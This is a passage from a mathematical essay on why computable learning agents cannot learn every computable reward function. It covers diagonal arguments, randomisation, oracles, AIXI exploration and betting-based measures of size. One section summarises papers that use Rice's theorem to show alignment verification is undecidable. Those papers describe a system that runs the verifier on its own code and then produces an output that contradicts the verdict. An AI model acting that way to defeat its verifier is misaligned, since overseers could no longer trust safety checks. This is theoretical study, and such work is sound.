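The number of situations in which P fails to answer is finite, but it can be enormous. If the true reward function's program is number 30, P may fail to answer in about a billion situations. If it is number 100, P may fail in about 10^30. If the numbering starts with the shortest programs, a program only 20 binary digits long can have a number above a million, and the bound on P's failures is then more than 2^1,000,000.

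P does not contradict the diagonal theorem, because P does not always answer. If P answered every time during the construction of its diagonal reward function, that function would be computable and P would always be wrong on it. This is impossible, because P learns all computable reward functions on average. So P must run forever at some point in the construction, which therefore stops after finitely many rewards.

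The construction breaks off almost at once. P has no programs to run in situation 1, so we give it a fixed estimate there. After one observation it can use only program 0, and after two or three observations it can use programs 0 and 1. The construction needs a wrong answer in every situation, and each wrong answer uses up a program. So by situation 4 at the latest, P has no program left and never answers.

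A designer could make P total by adding a deadline, such as returning 0 after a trillion steps without a result. The modified agent then has a genuine diagonal reward function, so it no longer learns every computable reward function on average. The designer cannot avoid this by ending only the searches that would never finish, because no program can pick these out.

P also depends on the next observation arriving whether or not the agent has answered, as it does in the basic setting. P can therefore start a fresh run in situation 6 even if its run in situation 5 never ends. In general reinforcement learning, the environment responds to the agent's actions, so an agent that computes forever before acting receives no further observations.

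Belot shows that the agent could return something less definite than an estimate, such as a probability, though this has a drawback. The probability of action 0 is ½ unless P answers. If P answers after k steps, the probability moves towards P's answer by 1/10^(k+1). A program can compute this probability to any accuracy, since a late answer changes it very little. Whenever P answers, the action with a probability above ½ is P's estimate, so the new agent learns every computable reward function on average too.

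However, no program can always tell whether a probability that matches ½ to a billion decimal places is exactly ½. An agent with computable probabilities could try to avoid this problem by keeping them at least a fixed distance from ½, with finitely many exceptions on each reward function. Belot proves that the reward functions it strictly learns in this way all lie inside one uniformly computable list, so it has the same limits as a total agent.

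Even a partial agent cannot strictly learn every computable reward function. Belot credits this result to Podnieks's *Comparing various concepts of function prediction. Part 1* (1974), and the proof is close to Gold's. Suppose that M, total or partial, strictly learns every computable reward function. After any observations σ, M must choose an action on some continuation of σ, because it learns the reward function that follows σ with 0s forever. A program can run M on all continuations in parallel until one run halts. It then extends σ to that continuation, rewards the action M did not choose, and repeats. This produces a computable reward function on which M makes infinitely many mistakes.

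M may be right for long stretches between these mistakes, so this argument does not rule out average learning. When the program runs the argument on P, the stretches must become very long, because P cannot give its k-th wrong answer before it has 2^(k−1) observations. The 20th wrong answer therefore requires more than half a million observations.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Computability theory has other impossibility results that sound similar. Suppose that in situation n, action 1 is rewarded if the n-th program halts when run with no input, and action 0 is rewarded if it runs forever. No computable agent strictly learns this reward function. If an agent made only finitely many mistakes on it, a programmer could store the correct rewards up to the last mistake and let the agent extend the sequence with its own estimates. The resulting program would determine which programs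 halt, which no program can do. By the same reasoning, any reward function that a computable agent strictly learns must be computable.

In the halting example, a single reward function defeats every computable agent. No computable reward function can do this. The example works because no program can compute its rewards, which also means no programmer could build an environment that reliably gives them. The diagonal theorem doesn't need hard questions; for example, the majority agent fails on simple alternation.

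By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's input–output behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. For example, no program can decide which texts compute a reward function.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI systems. The paper assumes a judge function that accepts or rejects a system's output for a given input. A system counts as aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. No verifier can decide this correctly for all systems, because a system could run the verifier on its own code, then produce an output the judge rejects if the verdict is "aligned" and only outputs the judge accepts if the verdict is "misaligned".

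This is also a diagonal argument, with its quantifiers in the same order (for every verifier, there is a system it misjudges). But the verifier has the system's complete code and must reach a final verdict about infinitely many inputs, whereas an agent in the basic setting sees only rewards and never has to announce that it has finished learning. The judge function, which Melo and colleagues take as given, is closer to what a learning agent would have to find out.

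Rice's theorem is also less restrictive than the diagonal theorem. A designer can still verify a particular system, or build one that is certain to pass. Melo and colleagues suggest taking any system that always halts, running the judge on each output, and replacing every rejected output with one that the judge accepts. The filtered system is aligned by the judge's standard, though perhaps not very useful. A designer cannot avoid the diagonal theorem by careful construction, because it applies to every total agent.

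Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument from Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite their own code. No program can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. This conclusion is stronger than Rice's theorem supports, because the theorem excludes only a method that works for all systems. A designer could still restrict a particular system to modifications that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach, but counts it among the "mandatory structural sacrifices" for safety.

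## Whether randomness or greater computing power helps

The diagonal construction works because a program can compute the agent's next estimate in advance. An agent could escape this by tossing coins, so that nobody can know its choices beforehand, or by having more computing power than any program.

### Agents that toss coins

Suppose the agent, after each list of observations, takes action 1 with some probability p and action 0 with probability 1 − p. No program can predict this agent's choices with certainty, but a program can compute their probabilities. The diagonal reward function now rewards the less probable action in each situation, or action 0 if the two are equally probable.

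The agent picks the rewarded action with probability at most ½ in each situation, so its expected reward over n situations is at most n/2. A policy that always takes the rewarded action earns n. The agent's shortfall is therefore at least n/2 on average and grows in proportion to time.

For example, suppose an agent chooses action 1 with probability (a + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of previous situations and a is how many of them rewarded action 1. Its diagonal reward function is 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and its chances of choosing correctly are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, …. Over ten situations its expected reward is about 4.6, while the deterministic majority agent earned 0 on its own diagonal reward function. Randomizing therefore raises the expected reward to almost half of the maximum, but can never raise it above half.

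Sometimes a program can only approximate p. For example, an agent with a fair coin can act with probability 1/3 by tossing it twice, taking one action on one of the four outcomes and the other action on two, and starting again on the fourth. There is no limit to the number of tosses this may take. A program can still compute p to any accuracy by following every possible series of tosses until the unfinished ones have a small enough total probability. In situation n, it computes p to within 1/2ⁿ and rewards the action that is less probable according to this estimate. If p is extremely close to ½, that may actually be the more probable action, but its probability is still at most ½ + 1/2ⁿ. These errors add up to no more than 1, so the agent's expected reward over n situations is at most n/2 + 1.

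An agent may also remember its earlier tosses. The program then averages over all of them, and the same limit holds for the average over many runs, though not for each run. For example, an agent might toss one coin at the start and then take either action 0 forever or action 1 forever. Its diagonal reward function is 0, 0, 0, …, on which it is always right with probability ½ and always wrong otherwise. Since the expected share of wrong choices never falls meaningfully below one half, no randomised agent learns its own diagonal reward function on average with probability above ½.

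The agent must also answer with probability one. This requirement rules out an agent that picks a program at random at the start and follows it forever. Such an agent has some chance of matching any computable reward function perfectly, but it might pick a program that never answers.

This construction settles a question Lattimore and Hutter left open. Part 2 of their Theorem 8 covers only deterministic policies. They note that a computable policy with access to random numbers might still be weakly asymptotically optimal, but add that "we feel this is unlikely". For any such policy, an environment can give a reward of 1 for the action the policy is less likely to take after the history so far, and 0 for the other. This environment is deterministic and, with the same treatment of near-ties, computable. The best possible value is always 1, while the policy's value is at most ½ plus an error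 that tends to zero. The gap between them therefore stays near ½ or above, so its average cannot tend to zero and the policy is not weakly asymptotically optimal, as they suspected. Randomness only reduces the gap from 1 to about ½.

### Small regret, large shortfall

Randomness helps much more with reducing an agent's regret, which is the difference between the total reward of the best single fixed action and the agent's own. A deterministic agent gets no reward on its diagonal reward function, so its regret over 10,000 situations is at least 5,000. A randomised agent can keep its expected regret over the same number of situations below 59 on every reward function.

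The method is called exponential weighting. Each action has a weight of e^(ηG), where G is the total payoff the action would have earned so far and η is a small positive number. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight.

The proof follows the total weight W of all N actions. At the start W = N. After T steps W is at least e^(ηB), where B is the payoff of the best fixed action. A standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding shows that at each step ln W rises by at most η times the agent's expected payoff, plus η²/8. If E is the agent's total expected payoff, then

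ηB − ln N ≤ ηE + η²T/8,

and dividing by η gives

B − E ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). For two actions and 10,000 steps, the minimum is about 59. The best η is about 0.024, so each success raises an action's weight by only 2.4%.

This agent has a diagonal reward function too. The two weights start equal, so action 0 is rewarded first. That makes action 0 slightly more probable, so action 1 is rewarded next, and the sequence alternates. Over 10,000 situations, the agent's expected total reward is about 4,971. Always taking the same action earns 5,000, and the best policy, which alternates, earns 10,000. The agent's regret relative to the best fixed action is therefore about 29, and its shortfall from the best policy is about 5,029. The regret is small even though the shortfall is large because no fixed action does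 well on this sequence either.

The agent can use the same method to weigh the advice of a million computable reward functions and compete with them instead of with fixed actions. The bound on its shortfall over 10,000 situations rises only to 263. The agent still earns about 5,000 at most on its diagonal reward function, so none of the million can agree with that function in more than about 5,260 of the 10,000 situations, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

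The regret bound requires that rewards not depend on the agent's current toss. If they could, the environment could always reward the action the agent didn't take, so the agent would earn nothing and its regret would again be at least 5,000. This matters in practice because most software replaces the coin with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that computes random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed. An agent with a known generator and seed is deterministic, and a reward function whose program contains copies of both can reward whichever action the agent doesn't take.

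Statisticians found the same pattern in weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), David Oakes showed that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Philip Dawid replied the same year with a simple counterexample in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. It then rains on every day with a 30% forecast and on no day with a 60% forecast.

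Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can avoid this by randomising, for example by tossing a coin to choose between forecasts of 49% and 51%. The weather may depend on all earlier forecasts and on the probability of each possible forecast today, but not on the result of today's toss. Such a forecaster becomes calibrated on every sequence, though it may learn very little. If wet and dry days alternate, a permanent forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

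### When rewards depend on the agent's policy

A randomised agent's diagonal reward function is still a fixed sequence, which another agent could learn. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments where the reward depends directly on the agent's action probabilities. It gives the example of self-driving cars. Drivers who know that these cars rarely take risks may cut them off more often, so careful driving brings less reward once other drivers expect it.

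One of their test problems, Death in Damascus, resembles the diagonal construction. The agent either stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo. Death can predict the agent's policy, but not the outcome of its random choice, and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent does. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. If it stays in Damascus with probability p, its expected reward is 20p(1 − p), which peaks at 5 when p = ½. An agent that chooses each city with equal probability therefore gets only half of the maximum reward on average, as it would on a diagonal reward function, but here its shortfall is zero because no other policy could do better.

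Many learning agents never find this policy. Bell and colleagues consider agents that estimate the value of each action and increasingly favour the highest. They prove that, with enough exploration, such an agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one where every action the agent takes has the highest expected reward given that it follows that policy. In Death in Damascus, only even mixing is ratifiable. The common ε-greedy agent takes the action it rates highest, except for occasional exploration that becomes rarer over time. Because it never mixes evenly, it never settles on a policy in this problem.

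Agents whose probabilities change smoothly with their value estimates do better. In simulations of a version with unequal payoffs, they reliably reached the best policy, which is to flee to Aleppo with probability 2/3, provided they became decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem on which even these agents provably never settle.

An agent that does settle may settle on a bad policy. In a version of Newcomb's problem, both actions pay more as the probability of taking action 1 rises, but under any given policy action 2 pays 5 more than action 1. Always taking action 1 earns 10, while always taking action 2 earns 5. Only the second policy is ratifiable, so an agent that explores enough and settles earns half of what it could have.

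### More computing power than any program

The other option is to stop requiring the agent to be computable. In the basic setting this solves the problem completely, because an agent with the full list of computable reward functions strictly learns them all by enumeration.

A less powerful agent can also succeed if it has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts on any given input. In situation n, the agent goes through all programs in order and uses the first one that halts on every input from 1 to n and agrees with all earlier observations. The true reward function's program always passes both tests, and each mistake permanently rules out the program the agent used. If the true program is number N, counting from 0, the agent makes at most N mistakes.

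An ordinary program can imitate this agent in a weak sense by assuming that every program runs forever until it sees that program halt, and revising its estimate each time it learns that it was wrong. For each situation the revisions eventually stop at the right estimate, but nobody can tell when they have stopped. Computability theorists call such a function limit computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which the user can interrupt whenever a preliminary answer is enough. Adding a computable rule for when to interrupt the program only produces another total agent with a diagonal reward function, as the deadline did for Podnieks's agent.

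### Exploration as a separate obstacle

The basic setting is easier for an agent than general reinforcement learning because every situation reveals which action was right. In general reinforcement learning, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and no amount of computing power can reveal what would have happened otherwise. Lattimore and Hutter use this limitation to prove, in part 1 of Theorem 8, that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments with any computable weights.

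The proof compares two environments. In the first, "up" always gives ½ and "down" always gives 0. For example, with geometric weights and g = 0.9, each time a policy takes "down" three times in a row, its value at the start of those three steps is at least 0.13 below the best possible. A strongly optimal policy therefore never does this after some step T.

The second environment is identical to the first until step T. After that, the third "down" in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later "down". The policy never encounters this difference, because it never takes "down" three times in a row again. Its value stays at or below ½, while a policy that switched to "down" would have a value of at least 0.81.

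A diagonal environment has to contain the agent's whole program, but the program for the second environment contains only the number T, so the argument also applies to uncomputable agents.

The argument does not cover agents that toss coins, as Leike emphasises. One such agent follows a policy that takes "down" at step t with probability 1/t^(1/3), and switches to "down" permanently if it ever sees a reward of 1. In the first environment, the expected loss from exploring tends to zero, so the policy meets the strong standard. The chance of three "downs" in a row starting at step t is roughly 1/t. These chances add up to infinity over separate groups of three steps, so with probability one the policy makes infinitely many such tests, and it discovers the higher reward in the second environment whatever T is. A deterministic policy that makes the same tests has a low value each time it starts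 one, but the randomised policy avoids this because its value is averaged over coin tosses that have not happened yet.

Part 3 of the theorem is about agents that look further ahead as time passes. With the weights γ(k) = 1/(k(k+1)), half of the weight remaining at step t lies beyond step 2t. So at step 1,000, a reward that the agent can unlock only by taking "down" from step 1,000 to step 2,000 is still worth having. But by step 2,000, an agent that tests for this reward has used half of all its steps on the test.

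Let "up" give ½ and "down" give ¼. If the policy runs such tests infinitely often, its average value repeatedly falls at least 1/64 below the best possible. If it stops testing after some step T, then in some computable environment the next test would have unlocked a reward of 1, and the gap there eventually stays at 1/8 or more. So with these weights, no deterministic policy meets even the weak standard.

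With geometric weights the agent always looks about equally far ahead, so a test of fixed length is long enough. Lattimore and Hutter use this to construct a policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability one in every deterministic computable environment. Most of the time it follows the best policy for the first environment on its list that agrees with everything seen so far. At step k it also starts, with probability 1/k, a burst of random actions lasting about log k steps. The bursts grow without limit, so they eventually become long enough for any test the agent needs, and one of them will happen to contain the right actions. Exploration takes up only about a hundred of the first million steps. No program can carry out this policy, because it needs a complete list of computable environments.

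An ideal Bayesian agent may not find the right amount of exploration by itself. The best-known such agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed as a model of universal intelligence. It assigns a positive weight to every environment in a very large class that includes all computable ones, updates the weights as it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent of this kind is.

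Leike explains Orseau's proof with an environment where one safe action always gives a reward of ½, while the other starts a long series of zeros. The series takes up nearly all of the value the agent could still expect, and a larger share the later it starts. If the agent gives this environment a weight of 1/1,000, it can always get an expected value of at least 1/2,000 by taking the safe action. If it kept exploring, its true value at the start of each exploration would shrink towards zero, and a Bayesian agent's expectation of its own value eventually matches its true value. Exploring must therefore eventually look worse than the safe action, and the agent stops. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". If the environment later changes so that the series ends in a permanent reward of 1, the agent never learns of it and stays ½ below the best possible value.

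Thompson sampling solves this with randomness. At intervals, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. An environment with a small weight is still drawn occasionally. Leike proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value tends to zero in every environment in its class, including those that involve chance.

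Leike and Hutter ask how much computing power such success requires. They start from Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to gain enough information and otherwise acts like AIXI. BayesExp needs exactly optimal policies, which are probably not limit computable. Leike and Hutter replace them with approximations whose errors shrink over time, and the resulting agent is limit computable. It is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided the distance it looks ahead grows sufficiently more slowly than time. A halting oracle is therefore also enough in this much wider setting.

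All this exploration can lose the agent a lot of reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that a weakly asymptotically optimal agent must try every deterministic computable policy infinitely often, for any number of steps in a row, in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up regularly. The proof assumes that the agent's environment doesn't already offer close to the maximum reward. If the agent tried some policy only finitely many times, it would miss out in another computable environment where one more trial led to maximum rewards forever.

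### Solomonoff and Levin's larger class

A non-computable agent can learn every computable reward function, but one may still want an agent that belongs to the same class as the functions it learns. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal method of prediction, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous. Sterkenburg presents this method as an attempt to escape diagonalisation by enlarging the class.

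The idea comes from ordinary programs. If partial programs are included, a program can list them all, and one universal program on the list can run any program on it. The diagonal argument fails here because the n-th program may never answer on input n, which leaves no value to flip.

Solomonoff and Levin do the same with probabilities. They feed a program random bits and let it print a sequence of 0s and 1s. Since the program may stop printing, the probabilities that the next symbol is 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1. For example, after printing 1, it might print 0 with probability ¼, print 1 with probability ½, and otherwise print nothing more. Such an assignment of probabilities is called a semi-measure. A second program can approximate from below the probability that the printed sequence begins in a given way, for example with 1 and then 0. It runs the first program on more and more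 possible inputs and adds up the probabilities of those that produce this beginning.

One program can list all of these semi-measures, and a sum of them with positive weights belongs to the same class. This universal mixture also predicts very well. A predictor's loss at each step is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the mixture gives a competing predictor a weight of w, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w). With a weight of 1/1,000, the difference is never more than 10, however long the sequence.

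A mixture over all probability assignments that can be approximated from below can itself belong to that class, but Sterkenburg shows by diagonalisation that its predictions do not. Predicting the next symbol after x requires dividing the probability of x followed by 1 by the probability of x. Both numbers rise as the approximations improve, but their ratio can go up or down, so the ratio need not be approximable from below.

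Leike and Hutter first proved this, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that resembles Putnam's original argument. If a program could approximate the predictions from below, it could carry out Putnam's construction, using 1s in place of red objects and placing a 0 wherever it finds that a 1 has a probability above ½ of coming next. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictions would be badly wrong on it infinitely often, even though the method is supposed to learn all computable sequences.

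The predictions are still limit computable, so enlarging the class again to include every limit-computable predictor would cover them, but each predictor in the larger class would still fail on some limit-computable sequence. A halting oracle can compute any such predictor's predictions, and the diagonal argument uses them to construct a sequence that defeats it. Sterkenburg points out that the same happens at every further level. More computing power always lets an agent learn the reward functions of a lower level, but never all those of its own level.

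He also doubts that limit-computable predictions are nearly as good as computable ones. Anyone who uses them must decide when to stop improving the approximation and act. If a program makes this decision, the whole procedure is computable and no longer universal, and if no program can make it, a computer cannot carry out the method.

### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid the contradiction by using randomness inside the oracle. One asks such an oracle whether a given program outputs 1 on a given input with a probability above some fraction q. The program may toss coins and use the oracle itself. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below q, but may answer at random if it is exactly q.

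A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above ½, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, where either answer is allowed.

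An agent with a reflective oracle can strictly learn every computable reward function. It mixes the predictions of all programs that use the oracle, then queries the oracle for the action the mixture favours. Each mistake at least halves the probability the mixture assigns to the observations, relative to the probability the true reward function assigns them, so the agent makes only finitely many mistakes. No reflective oracle is computable, because the agent would then be a computable agent that tosses coins, and no such agent can learn every computable reward function. However, Leike proves that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so they are no stronger than a halting oracle.

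Reflective oracles are mainly used in games where each player tries to learn the strategies of others who are learning too. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives some positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth. The condition is hard to guarantee because the best response to a set of strategies often lies outside the set, just as a diagonal reward function lies outside the set that an agent can learn. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues solve this problem with the class of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. This class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class itself.

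"A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" proves that Bayesian players in a known repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. Players who don't know the game can still converge to one in any computable game by using Thompson sampling. Their strategies are limit computable.

One of their examples, matching pennies, turns the diagonal construction into a game. Two players each choose a side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match and the second wins if they differ, so the second acts as a reward function constructed to contradict the first. If both players care mainly about the next round, they eventually choose each side about half the time. The first player then wins only half the rounds, but no strategy would win more, because the second player's choices are also random.

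All of this depends on every player using the same reflective oracle, since different oracles may settle the exact ties differently. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate players. They consider it more reasonable for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment, and suggest more tentatively that it might also fit members of a common culture.

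## In what sense the learnable reward functions have measure zero

For every total computable agent, the diagonal theorem gives a reward function on which the agent fails, but it does not show how common such failures are. The blog post that defines R_π asserts that the learnable reward functions have "measure zero", or probability zero. Whether this is true depends on the probability distribution. Under some distributions it is true for reasons unrelated to computability, and under others it is false. A related result about betting does depend on the agent being a program.

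### Rewards chosen by coin tosses

Suppose a fair coin toss determines which action is rewarded in each situation. Whatever the agent estimates, it has a probability of ½ of being correct. The chance of 20 correct estimates in a row is about one in a million, and it halves with each further estimate, so an unbroken run of correct estimates from any given situation onwards has probability zero. Such a run could begin in only countably many situations, and the probability that at least one of countably many probability-zero events occurs is also zero. The probability that the agent strictly learns the reward function is therefore zero.

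The agent also has probability zero of learning on average. The number of mistakes it makes in n situations has the same distribution as the number of heads in n fair coin tosses, so by the law of large numbers its error rate tends to ½ with probability one. The chance that it makes ten or fewer mistakes in 100 situations is about 1.5 in 10^17.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves the result for strict learning by counting, without a diagonal construction. As in the proof of Bārzdiņš's theorem, each reward function that an agent strictly learns matches the agent's own estimates after some finite list of observations. There are countably many such lists, so any agent, computable or not, strictly learns only countably many of the uncountably many reward functions. Counting fails for average learning because a single agent can learn uncountably many reward functions on average.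 For example, an agent that always estimates 0 learns on average any reward function that is 0 outside situations 1, 10, 100 and so on, and there are uncountably many of these.

Under the coin-toss distribution, the set of all computable reward functions also has probability zero, because it is countable and each function has probability zero. Such a measure-zero result therefore doesn't show whether an agent learns a few computable reward functions or all of them. For example, the agent with a halting oracle strictly learns every computable reward function, but the set of reward functions it learns still has probability zero.

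The claim could instead mean that the set of reward functions learnable by at least one computable agent has measure zero. For strict learning, this set is exactly the computable reward functions, so the claim means only that a sequence of coin tosses is computable with probability zero.

### Betting on the agent's estimates

A result about computability requires comparing the computable reward functions that an agent learns with those it doesn't. Both sets are countably infinite, so counting can't distinguish them, and Belot points out that ordinary topology can't either. Every finite list of observations can be extended to a computable reward function that the agent learns and to another that it doesn't, so both sets are dense. By a theorem of Wacław Sierpiński, any two countable dense sets of sequences have the same topological structure.

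Betting provides a finer comparison. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each situation, stakes part of it on one of the two actions. The gambler wins the amount of the stake if that action pays and loses it otherwise. These odds are fair if the rewards are set by flipping a fair coin, so the gambler's expected capital stays at 1, and the chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most 1/1,000. Unlimited growth therefore has probability zero. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that a set has probability zero exactly when some betting strategy makes the capital tend to infinity on every member of the set.

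Belot describes the computable version of this idea. A set of computable reward functions is effectively null if a single strategy makes the capital tend to infinity on every member and a program can compute that capital exactly, as a fraction, after any observations. Effective nullity describes the size of a set, not its probability. No probability distribution on the computable reward functions could give each of them probability zero, because there are only countably many and their probabilities must add up to 1.

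For a total computable agent A, the gambler can always stake half the capital on A's estimate. A correct estimate multiplies the capital by 3/2, and a mistake halves it. Three mistakes followed by ten successes turn a starting capital of 1 into (1/2)³ × (3/2)¹⁰, or about 7.2. If A makes only finitely many mistakes, the capital grows by half in every situation after the last mistake. The set of reward functions that A strictly learns is therefore effectively null.

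This strategy also works for average learning, because the capital grows as long as the error rate settles below about 36.9%. With smaller stakes, the gambler can profit from a smaller advantage. If A is right 55% of the time, staking half the capital loses money, but staking a sixteenth multiplies the capital by about 74 over 1,000 situations. A gambler who doesn't know how good A is can open a new account in each situation. The k-th account receives 1/2^k of the initial capital and always stakes 1/2^k of its balance on A's estimate. If A's error rate stays below ½ by some fixed margin, the accounts with small enough stakes grow without limit. So even the computable reward functions on which A beats chance in this sense form an effectively null set.

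Another diagonal argument shows that no computable betting strategy can increase its capital without bound on every computable reward function. If one could, it would mean little that the learnable reward functions have measure zero. For any computable strategy, we can define a reward function that, in each situation, rewards the action the gambler has not bet on. The gambler's capital then never rises above its initial value of 1, and the reward function is computable because the strategy is. For a gambler who stakes half the capital on the majority agent's estimates in each situation, this construction gives that agent's own diagonal reward function, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and the capital falls below a thousandth after ten situations.

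The set of all computable reward functions is therefore not effectively null. The union of two effectively null sets is effectively null, because a gambler can split the capital between two strategies. So the set of computable reward functions on which A fails is not effectively null.

This is the measure-zero result that depends on computability. The gambler has to run the agent to know where to bet, so the proof works only for agents that are programs. The result also applies to only one agent at a time. Each computable reward function is effectively null by itself, since a gambler can bet on it, and each is learnable by some agent.

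### Self-describing reward functions

A partial agent can strictly learn a set that is not effectively null, such as the set of self-describing reward functions. With all programs numbered, a reward function is self-describing if it begins with k 0s followed by a 1, and program k computes the whole function. An agent can estimate 0 until it sees the first 1, count the 0s before it to find k, and then run program k to get each later estimate. On a self-describing reward function, it makes one mistake, at the first 1. On other reward functions, program k may run forever, so the agent is partial.

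Self-describing reward functions can be arbitrarily complex, as Belot notes. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number. Given any computable reward function r, however complex, we can therefore write a program that finds its own number e, prints e 0s and a 1, and then continues with the entries of r from place e + 2 onwards. The result is self-describing and differs from r in at most the first e + 1 places.

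The same device works against any computable gambler: there is a program that prints as many 0s as its own number e, then a 1, and from then on rewards whichever action the gambler did not bet on. The gambler can at best double the capital in each of the first e + 1 situations, and gains nothing after that. If e is 30, the capital may reach about two billion, but it can't tend to infinity. So no computable strategy succeeds on every self-describing reward function, and the set of these functions is not effectively null.

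In *On the relative sizes of learnable sets* (1998), Kurtz, Smith and colleagues introduced this way of measuring what computable agents learn. Belot also credits them with the result about self-describing sequences. They found that learnable sets quickly become large as one relaxes the demands on the learner, while the sets of functions that a learner misses are always large.

The agent relies on the reward function beginning with the number of its own program, and an agent that used a different numbering would misread that number. Belot raises the objection that this is a trick and answers it for average learning, where Podnieks's partial agent succeeds on every computable reward function without such a hint. For strict learning, the example shows that a partial agent can learn a large set of reward functions, but not that it could learn a large set of those people would meet in practice.

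### A game instead of a bet

Topologists measure size differently, and their notion also has a computable version. In the Banach–Mazur game for a set of reward functions, two players take turns adding a finite block of 0s and 1s to build an infinite sequence. Player 1 wins if the finished sequence is in the set; otherwise Player 2 wins. The set is meagre if Player 2 has a winning strategy. The complement of a meagre set is called comeagre, and topologists regard its members as "typical". A set of computable reward functions is effectively meagre if a program can carry out a winning strategy for Player 2. The set of all computable reward functions is not effectively meagre, because if Player 2 follows a computable strategy and Player 1 adds a single 0 at every turn, the finished sequence is computable and Player 1 wins.

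If the agent is total, Player 2 adds each turn an entry that contradicts the agent's estimate. The agent then makes infinitely many mistakes, so the set of reward functions it strictly learns is effectively meagre.

Belot extends this to agents that merely beat chance, meaning their error rate eventually stays below ½ by some fixed margin. At each turn, Player 2 adds entries that contradict the agent's estimates until its success rate falls below one third. For example, if the agent's first ten estimates were all right, 21 contradicting entries bring its success rate down to 10/31. This happens at every turn, so the agent doesn't beat chance on the finished sequence. A total agent can therefore beat chance only on an effectively meagre set.

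This limit does not apply to partial agents either. In the game for the self-describing reward functions, Player 1 opens with k 0s followed by a 1, then adds a 0 at every later turn. For any computable strategy of Player 2, the recursion theorem guarantees that there is a k for which program k computes the resulting sequence, so Player 1 wins.

Belot points out that whether it helps more to let an agent stay silent on some observations or to tolerate rare mistakes depends on whether the reward functions must be computable. If they may be uncomputable, an agent that can stay silent still learns at most countably many of them, while one allowed rare mistakes can learn more. Among computable reward functions, a total agent allowed rare mistakes still succeeds only on an effectively meagre set, but an agent that can stay silent can succeed on a set that is not effectively meagre.

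A set of reward functions can be large under the betting definition but small under the game definition. One example is the set of reward functions in which each action gives reward 1 half the time in the long run. Coin tosses produce such a function with probability one, but the set is meagre, because Player 2 can add 1s at every turn until action 1 has given reward 1 more than two thirds of the time.

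The two notions also differ for partial agents. Belot proves that if a partial agent strictly learns every member of a dense set of computable reward functions, the set is effectively meagre. Belot also says it appears to be an open question whether the set must be effectively null. A variant of the self-describing functions shows that the set need not be effectively null.

An agent can divide the entries after the first 1 into blocks of length 2, 3, 4 and so on. It follows program k until some block consists entirely of 0s, and estimates 0 from then on. It strictly learns every reward function that is 0 from some point on, so the set it learns is dense. It also learns every self-describing function without an all-0 block. To defeat a gambler with such a function, a program prints its own number as before and then fills one block at a time. The gambler's capital stays the same on average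 over all ways of filling a block of length i, so some filling other than all 0s leaves it at no more than 1/(1 − 1/2^i) times its previous value. The program chooses such a filling for each block. These factors multiply to about 1.73 over all the blocks, so the capital at the end of each block stays bounded and can't tend to infinity.

Belot lists the same question for learning by enumeration on dense sets, where the answer is yes. Such an agent never answers again once it finds no match on its list, so it must be total to beat chance on every member of a dense set. The gambler with many accounts then grows rich. It remains open whether learning by enumeration can beat chance, or learn on average, on some set that is not effectively meagre. Belot expects it can't.

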